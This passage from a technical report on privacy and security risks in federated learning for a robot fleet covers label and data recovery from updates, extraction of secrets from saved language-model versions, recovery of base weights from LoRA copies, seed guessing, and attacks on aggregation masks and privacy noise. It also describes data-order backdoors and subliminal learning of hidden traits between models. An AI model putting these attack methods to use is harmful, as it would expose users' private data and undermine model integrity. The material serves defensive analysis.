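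The false pictures can be arbitrarily far from the real ones if the training data leave some direction unused. For example, the corner pixels of handwritten digits are nearly always black. If they are black in every training picture, the attacker could split a digit into two pictures, one with an extremely bright corner and one with an extremely negative corner, and the two corners would cancel. An attacker who knows that brightness can't be negative would reject this solution. This fits the team's experiments, in which the attack worked less well when the attacker knew less about the range of possible values.

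They also conclude that longer training makes networks harder to attack, because a network closer to the theoretical limit admits more false solutions. This is reassuring for a company that releases only a finished model, but less so for the robot fleet, because an attacker knows a lot about what pavements look like.

The proof concerns final weights, so it doesn't rule out attacks that use weight differences. A known random start might remove some of the false solutions. Random weights point in all directions, including those the data never use. Moving a picture a long way would therefore change which neurons it activates under the starting weights, and the split would no longer cancel exactly. This is an inference from the equations and needs testing.

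### What one honest update reveals

In a federated system, an honest-but-curious server can look at one client's update from one round, so it doesn't have to work backwards through all of training. Perifanis and Pavlidis tested this on their sketch classifier, where clients train only the last layer.

Labels are the easiest thing to recover. For each label $c$, the last layer's bias has the gradient

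$$g_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(p_{i,c} - [y_i = c]\big),$$

where $p_{i,c}$ is the probability the model gives to label $c$ for picture $i$, and the bracket is 1 if $c$ is the true label and 0 otherwise. Suppose a robot trains on one picture of a kerb and the model gives 0.7 to kerb, 0.2 to dog and 0.1 to puddle. The gradients are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Only the true label has a negative gradient, so the server knows that the picture showed a kerb.

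The model's mistakes can hide a label. If the robot also trains on a dog that the model takes for a kerb, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the average gradients become 0.3, −0.375 and 0.075. The server can still tell that there was a dog, but the kerb's gradient is now positive, so its sign no longer reveals the kerb. This also happened in the experiment, where a client trained on five sketches with five different labels. The model misclassified every sketch, and the simple rule found four of the labels. A refined rule found all five, but only when a setting that the attacker would have to guess was within a narrow range.

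The server recovered the sketches much less well. It searched for five drawings that would have produced the same update. The drawings it found matched the update almost perfectly, but they looked like textbook examples of each label. The client's "triangle" was a single diagonal stroke, but the server reconstructed a proper triangle. Measured pixel by pixel, the reconstructions were further from the client's sketches than blank pictures were. The last layer receives only the 1,280 numbers that the frozen layers compute from each drawing, and many different drawings lead to nearly the same update.

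Averaging several clients' updates weakened even the recovery of labels. The server now had to estimate how many sketches of each label the clients had used in total. The table compares the accuracy of its estimates with that of a guess that spreads the sketches evenly over all ten labels.

| Clients in the average | Sketches | Server's estimate | Even guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 87.5% | 80.0% |
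| 2 | 12 | 83.3% | 73.3% |
| 5 | 28 | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 56 | 75.0% | 80.0% |

With five or more clients, the server assigned sketches to labels less accurately than it would have by guessing. It still gained some information, because with two or more clients it never assigned a sketch to either of the two labels that no client had.

All of this assumes one plain training step per client, which gives the server the exact gradient. The team's own federated training used a full pass over the data with Adam, where the attack's basic calculation no longer holds. For the robots, freezing the base model and averaging many updates should therefore hide most of a picture's detail from an honest server. Even with both measures, a robot that suddenly starts sending updates about wheelchairs or hospital beds may reveal where it has been.

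### What clients can learn from old versions

Clients also receive a new version of the model each time they join a round, and they can save each one. In the two-robot example from the first section, the common weights moved by (0.10, 0.10), which is (40, 40) when multiplied by the 400 pictures. Robot 1 knows that it contributed (60, 0), so robot 2 must have contributed (−20, 40). Dividing by robot 2's 100 pictures gives its exact update, (−0.20, 0.40). Secure aggregation doesn't prevent this, because robot 1 uses only its own update, the total and the number of pictures. With 100 robots in the round, it would learn only the combined update of the other 99, so this leak is a serious concern for two hospitals but a minor one for a large fleet.

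Saved versions can leak data even without such a subtraction. Rashid, Dasu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering*, simulated 100 clients that fine-tuned language models over 700 rounds, with 20 clients per round. Some of the clients' texts contained invented phone numbers, credit card numbers and addresses. The common model was most likely to reproduce these secrets just after a round in which their owner trained, then gradually forgot them. Intermediate versions from those rounds leaked more secrets than the final model.

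A malicious client normally doesn't know who took part in a round, but it can use the public base model to help find out. It fine-tunes the base model once on ordinary text and once on ordinary text mixed with made-up secrets. The secrets cause unusually large changes in certain layers, mostly near the end of the network. The client then measures how far each saved version of the model has moved from the base model, which it couldn't do without the base weights, and checks which of the two patterns the changes resemble. With a single victim, this method found 86% of the rounds in which the victim took part, and the victim had taken part in 82% of the rounds it flagged.

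The attacker next gives the saved models the words that come before a secret, such as "Your verification code is", and reads what they predict. In the strongest version of the attack that did not interfere with the fleet's training, the attacker also exaggerated the suspicious changes in its own saved copies, and recovered 125 of 200 planted secrets from Google's Gemma 2B. Prompting the unmodified versions from the victims' rounds was 15% to 18% less effective.

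These figures are probably higher than a typical user's risk. In some tests the team repeated planted secrets up to 50 times, which makes them easier to memorise. The attacker also had to know the opening words, and an attempt counted as a success if any of the model's three best guesses was right. But real data contain repetition too. Of the 125 sensitive passages the team found in emails from the energy company Enron, more than half appeared at least twice.

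A robot that only labels pictures can't recite one in this way. However, a company whose robots also understand speech or write reports should assume that clients keep old versions, because deleting a version from the company's server doesn't delete copies that somebody has already made from a robot.

### Recovering a hidden base model

If a company's base model is public, someone who has a robot's weights can probably identify it even if the company keeps its choice secret. They can download the likely candidates and check which one is closest, since fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a little. The secret shuffling and rescaling that Tan and colleagues proposed against transfer attacks would disrupt a direct comparison, but the attacker could probably match each unit to the public unit whose weights have the most similar proportions.

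A company that trains a base model privately and never releases it can still expose the model's weights. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) shows that others can recover them if the company releases several copies with different LoRA adapters.

Suppose one layer of the base model is a 3 × 3 table of weights. The company makes copies for three cities and changes only the first row for city A, the second for city B and the third for city C. Each weight keeps its original value in two of the three copies, so an attacker with all three can recover the original table by taking the value that appears in at least two copies. An attacker with only the copies for A and B would see that they differ in the first two rows but couldn't tell which copy had changed which row.

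LoRA changes the whole table, but only in a few directions. If $W$ is the base model's table, copy $i$ has the weights

$$W_i = W + M_i, \qquad M_i = B_i A_i,$$

where $B_i$ and $A_i$ are thin tables, so $M_i$ has a low rank $r$. For a 4,096 × 4,096 table and a rank of 16, the adapter contains 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the table's 16.8 million. The attacker sees only the merged weights $W_i$ and looks for the single table $W$ that leaves a low-rank remainder in every copy:

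$$\min_{W,\,M_1,\dots,M_n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\lVert W_i - (W + M_i)\big\rVert^2 \quad \text{with } \operatorname{rank}(M_i) \le r.$$

The team's method, Spectral DeTuning, solves this one layer at a time:

1. Take the average of the copies as the first estimate of $W$.
2. Subtract the estimate from each copy and keep only the $r$ strongest directions of the difference. This is the current guess at that copy's adapter. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, finds these directions.
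3. Subtract each guessed adapter from its copy and average the results. This is the new estimate of $W$.
4. Repeat until the estimate stops changing.

The method often works better if it starts with a rank below $r$ and raises it gradually. The attacker doesn't need to know $r$ beforehand. The difference between two copies has a rank no higher than the sum of their adapters' ranks, so comparing all the pairs gives enough constraints to estimate each rank. The estimates were correct in every case the team tested.

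The method needs no training data and never runs the model. Horwitz and colleagues used five copies of an image classifier to recover a model that behaved almost exactly like the original. They also recovered the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with very small error, and reversed the preference training of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral language model. The Mistral recovery took less than five minutes on several desktop graphics cards.

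The equations also suggest that the attacker needs at least three copies. Two are never enough, because the attacker can split the difference between them into two adapters in many ways. Three should usually be enough in principle if the adapters are small and unrelated. The directions of copy 1's adapter then appear both in copy 1's difference from copy 2 and in its difference from copy 3, and normally no other directions do.

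How much this matters depends on how the fleet trains. If all 1,000 robots run the same averaged weights, stealing five robots gives the attacker five identical copies, so there are no differences for the method to compare. If each city or robot has its own LoRA adapter, five robots from different cities may be enough. Full fine-tuning should also defeat the method, because the weight changes generally aren't low-rank.

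The method also treats anything that all the copies share as part of the base model. If the company first trained a public model on a million private street scenes and then added an adapter for each city, the attacker would recover the model trained on the street scenes. That may be worse for the company than losing the original download. The attacker can then subtract $W$ from a city's copy to get the change caused by that city's data, which is the starting point for the reconstruction attacks described above.

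### Recognising a seed is easier than recovering it

Random starting weights can also leave traces that survive training. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave random sequences of tokens to untrained language models and recorded which token each model predicted next. If predictions were spread evenly across the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each token would come up about 0.002% of the time. A 1.2-billion-parameter model with seed 42 predicted token 23062 for 6.35% of the longest sequences, and with seed 43 it predicted token 20694 for 10.20%.

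The preference arises because common activation functions treat positive and negative numbers differently, so their average output isn't zero. The next layer's random weights turn this nonzero average into a shift in the same direction for every input. Attention, which mixes information from all the tokens in a sequence, strengthens the effect. The seed determines the random weights and therefore the direction.

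The effect was less clear in small models. In a small version of GPT-2 with the seed 42, the most common token was different at each of the three sequence lengths tested. In a small version of Llama 2, the most common token's share never exceeded 0.09%. The most common token would therefore be a poor fingerprint for such models.

Li, Tong and colleagues find that the biases persist through training, and they used them to build a fingerprinting method called SeedPrint. They report that it can distinguish models that differ only in their seed, even after extensive training on different data. If they are right, a fleet's fine-tuned language model would still carry a trace of its base model's first random weights, and an investigator or attacker could use that trace to link the two models. The work concerns language models, so it doesn't show that the robots' camera network carries a similar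 trace.

Searching for a base model this way also requires a test with a very low rate of false matches. If the test wrongly matches 1% of unrelated models, a search of 1,000 candidates would return about ten false matches and at most one correct one.

Even a perfect match between weights wouldn't reveal the seed that generated them. Recovering a seed means finding the number without being told, whereas recognising one means testing whether a model came from a particular candidate. An attacker who has the trained weights and knows the random generator can recognise a seed quite directly, by regenerating the starting weights from a candidate seed and measuring their correlation with the trained ones. For a million independent random weights, a wrong seed would typically give a correlation of about 0.001, positive or negative. If training leaves a correlation of only 0.01 with the true starting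 weights, the right seed still stands out because its correlation is ten times larger.

The same test recovers the seed if there are few enough candidates to try. If a company picked a number between 0 and 9,999, the attacker needs at most 10,000 tests. If it used 42, as many programmers do, the attacker may find the seed on the first test.

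## What does a leaked random seed expose?

A leaked seed exposes whatever the system used its random numbers to hide, so the damage depends on the seed's purpose. The robot company could use random numbers for at least six purposes, and only some of the seeds need to be secret.

| Purpose | Must the seed be secret? | What a leak gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Only if the company relies on unpublished starting weights | The random part of those weights, which can help an attacker rebuild training data |
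| Data order | Usually not, but outsiders must not be able to choose it | The order in which a robot used its pictures, but not the pictures |
| Client sampling | Yes, if the privacy guarantee counts on random sampling | Which robots took part in each round |
| Privacy noise | Yes | The noise, which the attacker can subtract from the result |
| Aggregation masks | Yes, apart from those the protocol reveals on purpose | A robot's update, if the attacker also has its masked message |
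| Update directions | No, because some systems share them by design | Nothing alone, but the whole update when combined with the numbers a robot sends |

### How aggregation masks cancel

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) presents the best-known protocol for secure aggregation, which hides each robot's update from the server. Each pair of robots agrees on a random number, called the mask, which one robot adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, as on a clock, so a masked update can take any value in the range, whatever the real update is.

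Suppose three robots have the updates 5, 8 and 4, and the arithmetic wraps around at 100. Robots 1 and 2 agree on the mask 37, robots 1 and 3 on 81, and robots 2 and 3 on 22.

| Robot | Update | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +37, +81 | 23 |
| 2 | 8 | −37, +22 | 93 |
| 3 | 4 | −81, −22 | 1 |

The messages add up to 117, which wraps around to 17. This is the sum of the three updates, because every mask is added once and subtracted once.

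A real update has one number for every trained weight, and each mask must be the same length. In a fleet of 1,000 robots that train only a last layer of 12,810 weights, each robot would need to share about 12.8 million random numbers with the other 999. Bonawitz and colleagues avoid this by having each pair agree on a short seed, from which both robots generate the same mask. The pair derives the seed by Diffie-Hellman key agreement, which lets two parties compute a shared secret even if others can read their messages. With about a thousand clients and a million 16-bit numbers per update, the protocol sent only 1.73 times as much data as sending the updates unprotected.

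If the server gets both of robot 1's seeds, it can regenerate the masks 37 and 81 and subtract them from the message 23. The result is −95, which wraps around to 5, the robot's private update. One seed isn't enough, because subtracting only 37 leaves 86, and the other mask still hides the update. In a fleet of 1,000, the server would need all 999 of a robot's seeds. However, the robot computes them all from one secret key, so stealing that key is enough.

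An outsider with the key would still need the robot's message, which travels over a private channel. The server already has the message, so it gains the most from a leak. *EIFL* (2026), a protocol that also tries to protect the combined model from the server, still relies on this masking scheme and assumes that the seeds stay hidden.

### How the protocol reveals some seeds safely

When a robot loses its connection or runs out of battery, its masks don't cancel. If robot 3 drops out after agreeing on its masks, the server receives only 23 and 93, which add up to 16 after wrapping. The correct sum for robots 1 and 2 is 13. The extra 3 comes from the masks 81 and 22, so the server needs robot 3's seeds to remove it.

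The protocol prepares for this by having every robot split its secret key into shares and give them to the others. *LightSecAgg* (2021) describes a case with three clients in which any two shares are enough to recover the key. To split the number 50, for example, a robot can draw a straight line with height 50 at position 0 and a random slope, say 10. The shares are the line's heights at positions 1, 2 and 3, which are 60, 70 and 80. Any two shares determine the line and its starting height of 50, but many lines with different starting heights pass through any single share. The real method uses remainders after division by a large prime number, so a single share reveals nothing about the key.

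Rebuilding robot 3's key creates a new risk, because the robot may only be slow and its message, 1, may arrive later. The server could then add 81 and 22 back to the message, get 104, and read the update, 4. A malicious server could do this to any robot by falsely claiming that the robot had dropped out.

Bonawitz and colleagues therefore add a second mask, which each robot generates from a private seed that it also splits into shares. Suppose robot 3's private mask is 50, so its message is 51. A server that knows robot 3's pairwise masks can remove them, but this leaves 54, the update plus the private mask. For each robot that drops out, the others reveal their shares of its secret key. For each robot that finishes, they reveal their shares of its private seed. An honest robot never reveals both kinds of share for the same robot. The server therefore normally learns one of the two kinds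 of mask for each robot, and the other kind keeps the update hidden.

The server could still tell some robots that robot 3 dropped out and others that it finished, and collect both kinds of share. To prevent this, robots in the stronger version of the protocol sign the list of those that finished and check one another's signatures before revealing any shares. They also register their identities on a public list, so the server can't freely invent robots. Bonawitz and colleagues prove that the server learns only the sum unless enough robots collude with it to rebuild a secret. The proof assumes that the seeds are random and that nobody steals them.

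A malicious robot could use the wrong seed. If robot 2 used the mask 60 where robot 1 used 37, the total would be 94 instead of 17. *zPROBE* (Ghodsi, Javaheripi and colleagues, 2022) argues that attackers have little reason to do this, because they can't control the resulting error and the server can easily detect it. Its protocol still makes each client prove that it generated its masks correctly, without revealing the seeds.

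### Noise that an attacker can subtract

Differential privacy also depends on hidden random numbers. Suppose the company publishes how many people are in a dataset. The true count is 10,000 without a certain person and 10,001 with them. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the company adds random noise that is typically around 10 in size, and publishes 10,007. An attacker who doesn't know the noise learns almost nothing about whether that person is in the dataset, because neither true count is more than about 1.1 times as likely as the other to produce 10,007.

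An attacker with the seed can regenerate the noise and subtract it from the released count. If the noise was +6, the true count was 10,001 and the person is in the data. The noise is no longer random to this attacker, so no value of $\varepsilon$ describes the remaining protection.

In federated learning, the server often adds the noise to the combined update. Anyone who has the seed for that noise and two consecutive versions of the model can subtract the noise and get the exact combined update. If only two hospitals took part in the round, either could then work out the other's update, as in the previous section.

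The robots could also add noise themselves, which protects them from the server, but then every robot needs its own seed. Suppose the factory copies the same software image, including the seed, onto every robot. Robots 1 and 2 have the updates 5 and 8 and both add the noise 41, so they send 46 and 49. The owner of robot 1 knows 5 and 46 and can work out the noise. They can then subtract it from any other robot's message they intercept to get that robot's update. Shared noise also harms accuracy, because it doesn't average out across the fleet.

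*Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) advises developers to seed parallel generators differently, and never to write seeds into the code, read them from configuration files or save them. This conflicts with the research habit of recording seeds. Holohan (2023), in *Random Number Generators and Seeding for Differential Privacy*, accepts fixed seeds for testing and for data that aren't sensitive, but says a real release should use a cryptographically secure generator. A company that tests its noise with a fixed seed must therefore remember to remove it before deployment, because the software will run normally even if the seed is still there.

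Slightly imperfect noise is a much smaller problem than a known seed. *Empirical Analysis of Randomness Quality in Differential Privacy Mechanisms* (Gerolimetto Fabrello, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested the counting query above a million times with noise from each of several random sources, some of them deliberately damaged. The tests detected deviations from the expected privacy loss only when about one bit in every 8 to 16 had been tampered with. Even a detectable deviation doesn't necessarily break the guarantee, according to the paper. Three of the four authors are affiliated with Random Power, which sells the hardware generator used as the reference. But an ordinary cryptographic software generator also passed the tests, so the results don't suggest that the robots need special hardware.

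Such tests can't detect a leaked seed. The noise is statistically perfect whether or not somebody else has a copy of the seed, so the company has to protect the seed itself.

### Hiding who took part

Random sampling of clients can strengthen a privacy guarantee, as Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, note. If the server picks 100 of the 1,000 robots at random for a round, an attacker must allow for a 90% chance that a given robot's pictures weren't used at all. When each client takes part with probability $q$, and the noise alone would give a privacy setting of $\varepsilon$, the setting for the round improves to

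$$\varepsilon' = \ln\!\big(1 + q\,(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)\big).$$

With $q = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, this gives about 0.16. One robot's data can then change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.17, compared with 2.72 without sampling.

The calculation assumes that the attacker doesn't know who took part. An attacker with the sampling seed, the code and the list of available robots can rerun the selection. $\varepsilon$ then goes back to 1 for the rounds in which the victim took part. The noise still protects the robots, but the company would be claiming a stronger guarantee than they have.

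Rashid and colleagues simulated a malicious client that had to infer from changes in the weights which rounds its victim trained in. With the sampling seed, the client could look up those rounds instead.

Even a secret seed doesn't hide participation from everyone. The server chooses the clients, so random sampling gives no extra protection against it. Someone watching a robot's network traffic may also notice when it uploads an update. A company can therefore rely on sampling for extra protection only against attackers who see just the finished model or its answers.

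### Guessing a seed that nobody leaked

An attacker may not need a leak if there are few enough possible seeds to try them all. The previous section described how to recognise a seed by comparing its random numbers with a model's trained weights. Privacy noise should be even easier to recognise, since no training changes it after the server adds it. If the noise is as large as the update it hides, noise generated from the right seed has a correlation of about 0.71 with the published change in the weights, while noise from a wrong seed has almost none.

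Image generators provide the best recent evidence that guessing seeds works in practice. They start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture that keeps traces of the noise. In *Prompt Pirates Need a Map*, Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues (2025) tried every possible seed for pictures shared on the website CivitAI. They recovered about 95% of the seeds, taking 140 minutes per seed.

This was possible because the default random number generator in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, uses only the last 32 bits of a seed when it runs on an ordinary processor. Choosing a longer seed therefore gives a developer no benefit. For example, the seeds 7 and 4,294,967,303 produce the same numbers.

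If testing all 4.3 billion possible seeds takes 140 minutes, the attack tests about half a million seeds per second. The table applies that speed to other ranges. An attack on a federated system could be faster or slower, because testing a seed would take a different amount of work.

| Possible seeds | Where the range occurs | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Reference code for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.2 seconds |
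| 1 billion | TensorFlow's version of the Keras library | 33 minutes |
| 4.3 billion ($2^{32}$) | PyTorch's default generator on an ordinary processor | 140 minutes |
| $2^{128}$ | Seeds that the NumPy library draws for itself | About $2 \times 10^{25}$ years |

Holohan warns that a 32-bit seed is vulnerable to this attack even if the generator is cryptographically secure. Seeds chosen by hand are even easier to guess, because people favour numbers such as 0, 1, 42 and 1234.

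Federated software has similar weaknesses. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026), a survey of random numbers in machine-learning software, reports that TensorFlow Federated takes its privacy noise from a library whose generators use the system time as their default seed. If the clock counts microseconds and an attacker knows the hour a round ran, there are 3.6 billion possible seeds, fewer than a 32-bit seed allows. The survey also found that another platform, FedML, uses PyTorch's generators. On an ordinary processor with the default generator, its noise may therefore come from at most 4.3 billion possible sequences. Mächtle and colleagues did not test their attack on either platform, so it is an inference that the attack would work against federated noise.

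An attacker can also work out a generator's internal state from its output. The Mersenne Twister, which Python uses by default, stores 624 numbers, and anyone who observes 624 consecutive outputs can recover all of them and predict what comes next. NumPy's newer default generator is harder to break, but Holohan cites an attack that recovered its state with 20,000 hours of processor time. So a long seed isn't enough if the generator isn't secure. The attack would be harder on a federated system, where the attacker would see noisy weights rather than raw outputs, but someone who knows some of the true values could recover part of the noise.

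### Systems that share seeds by design

Some federated systems send seeds to everyone on purpose, because a seed can replace a very long message. These systems use zeroth-order training, which tries small changes to the weights and measures the error to work out how to update them. Standard training computes the gradient by working backwards through the network, which takes a lot of memory. *Federated Full-Parameter Tuning of Billion-Sized Language Models* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that standard training may need more than 20 gigabytes for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Zeroth-order training needs only as much memory as running the model.

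Take a model with two weights, currently $w = (0, 0)$, and suppose a robot's error on its private data is

$$L(w) = (w_1 - 1)^2 + (w_2 - 2)^2.$$

The robot doesn't compute the gradient. One step works like this:

1. The robot picks a seed, say number 7, and generates a random direction from it, $z = (0.5, 1)$.
2. It moves the weights a tenth of the way along $z$ and measures an error of 4.5125. It moves them equally far the other way and measures 5.5125.
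3. It divides the difference, −1, by the total distance of 0.2. The result, −5, is the slope of the error along $z$.
4. With a step size of 0.1, it changes the weights by $-0.1 \times (-5) \times (0.5, 1) = (0.25, 0.5)$. The error falls from 5 to 2.8125.

The robot then sends only the seed number, 7, and the slope, −5. Anyone with the same generator and the step size can rebuild the update, (0.25, 0.5), exactly. The robot would still send only these two numbers per step if the model had three billion weights.

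Qin and colleagues built a system called FedKSeed on this idea. If every step used a new seed, a robot that joined later would have to replay all the steps that the others had taken. With 50 clients, 200 steps per client and 30 rounds, that is 300,000 steps, and the team estimates that replaying them for a 3-billion-parameter model would take over 60 hours on an Apple laptop. FedKSeed therefore reuses a fixed pool of $K$ seeds and keeps one running total $a_j$ for each. A client gets the current model from

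$$w = w^0 - \eta \sum_{j=1}^{K} a_j\, z_j,$$

where $w^0$ is the pretrained base model that every client already has. Communication stays under 18 kilobytes per round. At four bytes each, this leaves room for about 4,500 numbers, so the pool can contain at most a few thousand seeds. In simulated tests, FedKSeed scored on average 7% higher than the best practical alternative on a measure of how closely the model's answers match reference texts.

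The small message size also helps an attacker. Stealing a fleet's current language model normally means copying gigabytes, but here the base model may be a public download, and everything the fleet has learned since fits into 18 kilobytes. An eavesdropper who has the base model and knows the step size and the random number generator can rebuild the current model by intercepting one message from the server to a client. The company should therefore encrypt these messages as carefully as it would the full weights.

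The slopes also reveal something about a robot's data, though less than a full gradient would. The true gradient in the example is (−2, −4), but (−10, 0) would give the same slope of −5 along $z$, so one slope isn't enough to distinguish them. A slope along a second direction would determine the gradient in this two-weight example, but with three billion weights, 200 steps leave almost all of the gradient unknown.

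But an attacker who only wants to check a guess doesn't need the whole gradient. In FedKSeed, each step uses a single text. To test whether a client has a certain text, the server could rebuild the client's weights at each step, calculate the slope the text would have produced, and see if it matches the number the client sent. This is an inference from the method's equations. Secure aggregation should prevent it if each client adds up its slopes for each seed and sends only the masked totals, since the server needs only the sum of those totals.

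### Do random directions protect privacy?

The random directions could act as privacy noise, so some researchers have asked whether zeroth-order training needs any added noise. In tests by Tang and colleagues (2024), attacks on models trained this way without added noise succeeded about as often as attacks on models trained the ordinary way with differential privacy at $\varepsilon = 10$.

Gupta, Razaviyayn and Sharan (2025) prove in *On the Inherent Privacy of Zeroth Order Projected Gradient Descent* that the random directions give no privacy guarantee when training begins from a fixed starting point. In their counterexample, everyone's record consists of zeros and the error is zero whatever the weights are, so the slope is zero in every direction and the update is exactly zero. If one person's record is changed so that the error forms a bowl, a random direction gives a nonzero slope with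 probability 1 anywhere except the bottom of the bowl. An attacker who sees one update can therefore tell whether the record changed, even without knowing the seed, and differential privacy does not allow such certainty for any finite $\varepsilon$.

The fixed starting point is a realistic assumption for a fleet, because every robot begins from the same base model. Gupta and colleagues also studied a case more favourable to privacy, with a random start that the attacker never sees and no access to intermediate models. Even then, for some simple error functions, the privacy loss can grow faster than linearly with the number of steps.

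Both results concern worst cases, so they don't contradict Tang and colleagues' measurements. The random directions may give typical data some protection, but a company can't promise its users any. An $\varepsilon$ of 10 is also a weak privacy setting. The proof holds even if attackers don't know the seeds, and in a system like FedKSeed they do. Adding separate noise with a secret seed avoids the problem, and Gupta and colleagues' result doesn't apply to methods that do this.

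*Efficient Exact Unlearning for Federated Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Yin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the server generates a fixed pool of seeds at the start of training and shares it with all the clients. The system is designed for unlearning, which means removing a person's influence from the model when they ask for their data to be deleted. It records which clients took part, which examples each one used and which seeds each one picked. If someone deletes a picture that the fleet first used in round 40, the system can keep the first 39 rounds and replay only the rest. In the experiments, replay took up to 56.1% less time than retraining.

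These records reduce the computation needed for deletion, but they also list who trained when, which random sampling is supposed to hide. An attacker who steals the records could learn this without the sampling seed. One of the two methods also adds random noise to make unlearning more efficient. If a company wanted the same noise to provide differential privacy, it couldn't safely keep a record that lets others regenerate the noise. The company could encrypt such records and delete them once it no longer needs to replay a round, but later deletion requests would then require more retraining.

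### Tampered generators

An attacker who can change the generator doesn't need to know any seed. Dahiya and colleagues tested this on randomised smoothing, a method for certifying that small changes to a picture won't change a network's answer. The method adds random noise to the picture many times and counts how often the network gives each label. If the most common label has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, no change smaller than

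$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the majority answer. Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a distance on the bell curve.

Suppose a robot's network chooses only between "kerb" and "puddle", and labels 84.1% of the noisy pictures "kerb". Then $R$ is about $\sigma$. If someone has tampered with the generator so that the noisy pictures stay too close to the original, the network may label 97.7% of them "kerb". The formula then gives about $2\sigma$, so the certificate covers changes twice as large as it should.

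Dahiya and colleagues changed one bit in every 64 inside NumPy's default generator. The method then overestimated or underestimated robustness by a factor of up to 81, yet the altered generator still passed the randomness tests recommended by NIST, the US standards institute, at their default settings. One bit can matter this much because of how NumPy uses 64 random bits to draw noise from a bell curve. Eight bits pick a section of the curve, one decides whether the noise is positive or negative, and others set the exact value. Tampering with the sign bit alone could push all the noise in one direction.

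This seems to conflict with Gerolimetto Fabrello and colleagues, who saw no effect on differential privacy until they changed about one bit in 8 to 16. The two teams tested different methods, and the choice of bits probably also matters. Gerolimetto Fabrello and colleagues let the data determine which bit to change, which spread the damage over many positions, whereas Dahiya and colleagues designed their change to do harm. A generator tampered with specifically to weaken privacy noise could therefore do more damage than the 2026 measurements suggest.

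The experiment didn't involve a fleet, but every robot with the same library would have the same faulty generator. A company could test the noise as well as the raw bits, for example by checking that the noise is symmetric and has the right spread. Those tests wouldn't catch a generator whose output looks perfect but is predictable to its designer. Dahiya and colleagues mention Dual_EC_DRBG, which the US National Security Agency promoted as a standard and the security company RSA made the default in one of its products. Weak randomness can also make cryptographic keys guessable.

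### Attacks on the order of the data

Changing only the order of the training data can change what a network learns. Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0, and trains on two pictures. Picture A has the target 1 and picture B has the target −1, and each moves the weight halfway towards its target. If A comes first, the weight goes to 0.5 and then to −0.25. If B comes first, it goes to −0.5 and then to 0.25, so the same data leave the weight with the opposite sign.

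Dahiya and colleagues knew of only two earlier attacks that exploited randomness in training, and both planted backdoors. One manipulated the order of the data, and the other manipulated random changes to the training pictures, such as crops or rotations. An attacker who controls the order can plant a backdoor without adding false pictures or labels, so inspecting the dataset wouldn't reveal the tampering.

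An attacker gains much less from knowing the seed for the data order than from choosing it. Someone who learns the seed can tell that picture 312 came before picture 87, but not what either picture shows. To choose a useful order, the attacker also needs to know, at least roughly, how different pictures affect the model. Software inside the training program could measure this, but an outsider who picks a seed in advance usually couldn't.

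In a federated fleet, a malicious owner could reorder their robot's pictures, but averaging would dilute the effect, and the owner could already return any weights they like. The risk is greater if the company collects all the pictures and trains in one data centre, because a tampered program there would control the order of the whole dataset.

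## Do copies of one base model pass hidden traits to each other more easily?

Copies of one base model usually pass hidden traits to each other more easily than unrelated models do, but experiments from 2026 show that unrelated models can sometimes do it too. In this effect, called subliminal learning, a teacher model with some trait produces data unrelated to that trait, and a student model trained on the data acquires the trait anyway. A backdoor in the starting weights reaches every robot directly, whereas a hidden trait could begin in one robot and spread to others that learn from its outputs, and the company could read all of the training data without finding anything wrong.

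### Learning to love cats from numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes their design in four steps:

1. The researchers give the teacher a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats.
2. They ask it to do something unrelated, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, and collect its answers.
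3. They fine-tune the student on these questions and answers. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

Between the second and third steps, a filter removes any answer that refers to the trait.

In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) repeated this with Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles text and pictures. They kept only the answers made up entirely of numbers and trained each student on 100,000 examples. When they asked the models which animal they loved, the original model named a cat in 8% of its answers and the students did so in 42%.

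The students mostly picked up the teacher's topic rather than its attitude. Students of a teacher that hated cats also named a cat as an animal they loved, in 39% of answers. For the colour crimson, the students picked up the teacher's attitude too, so the result depends on the trait. Students may also acquire a related trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that a teacher that preferred emerald could raise a student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". In 678 of their 900 evaluations, some other trait increased more than the teacher's own. A company that tests its robots only for the trait it suspects could therefore miss the one they acquired.

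*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes another of Cloud and colleagues' experiments, which is closer to the robots' camera network. The teacher network learned to recognise handwritten digits, but it also had extra outputs that didn't stand for any digit. The student had the same starting weights as the teacher and was trained only to reproduce these extra outputs on images of random noise. It never saw a digit or the teacher's answers about digits, but it still gained some of the teacher's ability to recognise digits.

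Cloud and colleagues also tried teachers and students with different base models, and the traits did not transfer. This made shared starting weights look like a requirement.

### Why the same start helps

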